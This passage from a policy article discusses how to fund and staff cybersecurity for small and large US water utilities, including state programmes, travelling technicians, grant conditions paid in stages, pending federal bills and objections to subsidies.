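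AI companies have mostly contributed access to their own products, which a utility can't use to pay a technician or buy a firewall. The open letter that OpenAI published in August did not commit any of these companies to giving money.

A White House initiative connects Texas water utilities with security companies that have agreed to help for free, according to Smart Cities Dive. Sabin (2026) reports in *Trump administration tests cyber and AI tools to secure Texas water systems* that the pilot lasts six months and may expand to other states. Six months is long enough to find exposed controllers and close them off, but it is a short time for monitoring. A utility that comes to rely on a donated service will need to know what it will cost after the pilot ends.

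### Sending people instead of money

A two-person utility that receives a $50,000 grant still has to choose a contractor, judge the work and complete the grant reports. A visit from someone who already knows what to do may help it more than the money.

Governments used to share some of this help through the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC). According to Quinlan, it gave free monitoring and other resources to 18,000 organisations, including public utilities and hospitals, before the federal government withdrew part of its funding. Senator Mark Warner has proposed restoring the money, according to GovTech's *Senate Bill Would Restore Federal Funding for MS-ISAC* (2026). *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services*, from CIS, the nonprofit that runs the centre, advises governments that they can pay for membership out of the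 federal grant programme for state and local governments. Congress has let that programme lapse.

States have filled some of the gap. Pew finds that some are strengthening water cybersecurity while local utilities still struggle. New Hampshire uses part of its revolving fund for its "Cybersecurity In-a-Box" programme, which gives water systems a standard set of tools, new hardware and a redesigned network. A standard design means that each town doesn't have to hire its own expert, but any mistake in it would be repeated in every system that uses it. Michigan and Ohio organise civilian volunteers who can help public bodies after an attack, but these volunteers have other jobs and can't monitor a plant's network every night.

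The Water Watch Center, run jointly by the National Rural Water Association and a group of volunteer hackers called DEF CON Franklin, offers more regular support. Geller reported in November 2026 that the centre pays technology and security companies to provide rural utilities with intrusion detection and advice, and that it has reached utilities in 26 states. The utilities pay nothing. In 2023 the rural association joined the lawsuit against EPA's security inspections, so it may be able to reach managers who would not welcome a regulator.

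Someone still has to promote free security help to utilities. A busy operator may ignore an unfamiliar caller who offers it, which is often a sensible precaution. For an earlier training pilot described in the Cyber Readiness Institute's *Water Utilities Need Cyber Support*, the institute's staff phoned more than 1,000 utilities and its experts spoke at conferences and webinars.

Technicians who already visit small utilities avoid that problem. The US Department of Agriculture funds "circuit riders", who travel between rural water systems to help with pumps, leaks and paperwork. AWWA supports a bill that would add cybersecurity to their work. On these visits, technicians could change passwords, turn mode switches and look for forgotten modems. If each extra technician cost $120,000 a year, including travel, and visited 100 utilities a year, reaching 45,000 small systems once every three years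 would take 150 technicians and cost $18 million a year. These figures are illustrative and exclude equipment and monitoring.

### Attaching a standard to the money

Grant and loan conditions can impose a standard without the legal dispute that stopped EPA's inspections, because a utility accepts the conditions when it takes the money. Indiana requires water systems that want revolving-fund finance to assess their cyber vulnerabilities periodically. New Mexico's loan terms require borrowers to follow the state's cybersecurity laws. CISA and the White House cyber office have published model conditions that other states can copy.

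A required assessment doesn't ensure that anyone fixes the problems it finds. EPA offers water systems free assessments by a contractor, but only the utility and the contractor see the results. This privacy encourages honest answers, but a lender relying on these assessments could know that a town had completed one without knowing whether its pump controller still had a factory password.

Grants would be more effective if they were paid in stages. For example, a state could give a town $20,000 of a $60,000 grant upfront. It would pay another $30,000 after an inspector confirmed that no controller was reachable from the internet, that staff had changed every factory password, and that the controllers' mode switches were in the run position. The last $10,000 would follow a second inspection a year later, in case a contractor had reopened a connection.

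The first payment has to be large enough for a poor town to begin work, and the funding conditions have to be short enough for a staff of two to follow. The conditions bind only the utilities that apply. A town that never applies can leave its controller on the open internet, so conditions can supplement a legal duty but can't fully replace one.

### Proposals since the July attacks

Within weeks of the attacks, federal and state lawmakers were proposing new money for hardening (Teale, 2026, *States, feds scramble to prevent more water cyberattacks*). Some older bills also gained supporters.

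| Proposal | What it would fund | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Water Cyber Shield Act | $600 million a year for water cybersecurity, alongside tiered standards | Introduced in August 2026 |
| Renewal of the state and local grants | $300 million requested for one year | Stalled in the Senate |
| Cybersecurity for Rural Systems Act | Security help from circuit riders | Awaiting action in Congress |
| Plan by Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky | Stronger defences at large utilities and hands-on help at small ones | Published in October 2026 |

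Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky call for federal support for both halves of their five-part plan. They count about 450 large water systems, 4,500 medium-sized ones and 45,000 that serve 3,300 people or fewer. They say many of the small systems fall below a "cyber poverty line" because they lack the money, staff and knowledge for effective security. They consider the Texas pilot well intentioned but argue that it does not address the underlying causes.

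Their division by size matches the costs. Giving each of the 45,000 small systems $50,000 a year would cost $2.25 billion, nearly four times what the Water Cyber Shield Act would provide for the whole sector. Sharing technicians and monitoring is the only affordable way to reach most of these systems. The case for subsidising large utilities is weaker, since they can afford $8 a year per customer. A binding standard could make them spend it at little cost to the federal budget, with help for those in poor cities.

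One objection to all new grants is that they buy equipment nobody maintains. If a town receives $100,000 of equipment that costs $15,000 a year in licences, updates and repairs, it will spend $150,000 of its own money over ten years. A town that can't afford this will stop updating equipment such as firewalls, and an intruder may get in through an outdated firewall. This is a good reason to fund services for several years, or to require a maintenance budget before any purchase. The objection hardly applies to the circuit riders, because they leave little behind that needs a subscription.

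Another objection is that subsidies reward neglect. Suppose one town raised its water rates in 2024 to secure its controllers, while its neighbour waited and got a grant in 2026. The first town now has a reason to wait next time. Matching requirements weaken this incentive by making every recipient pay part of the cost, but they also exclude towns that neglected security because they had no money. A fairer programme could let towns that have already done the work spend their grants on upkeep, and set the required contribution by residents' income. The objection is much harder to answer for large utilities that could have paid and chose not to.
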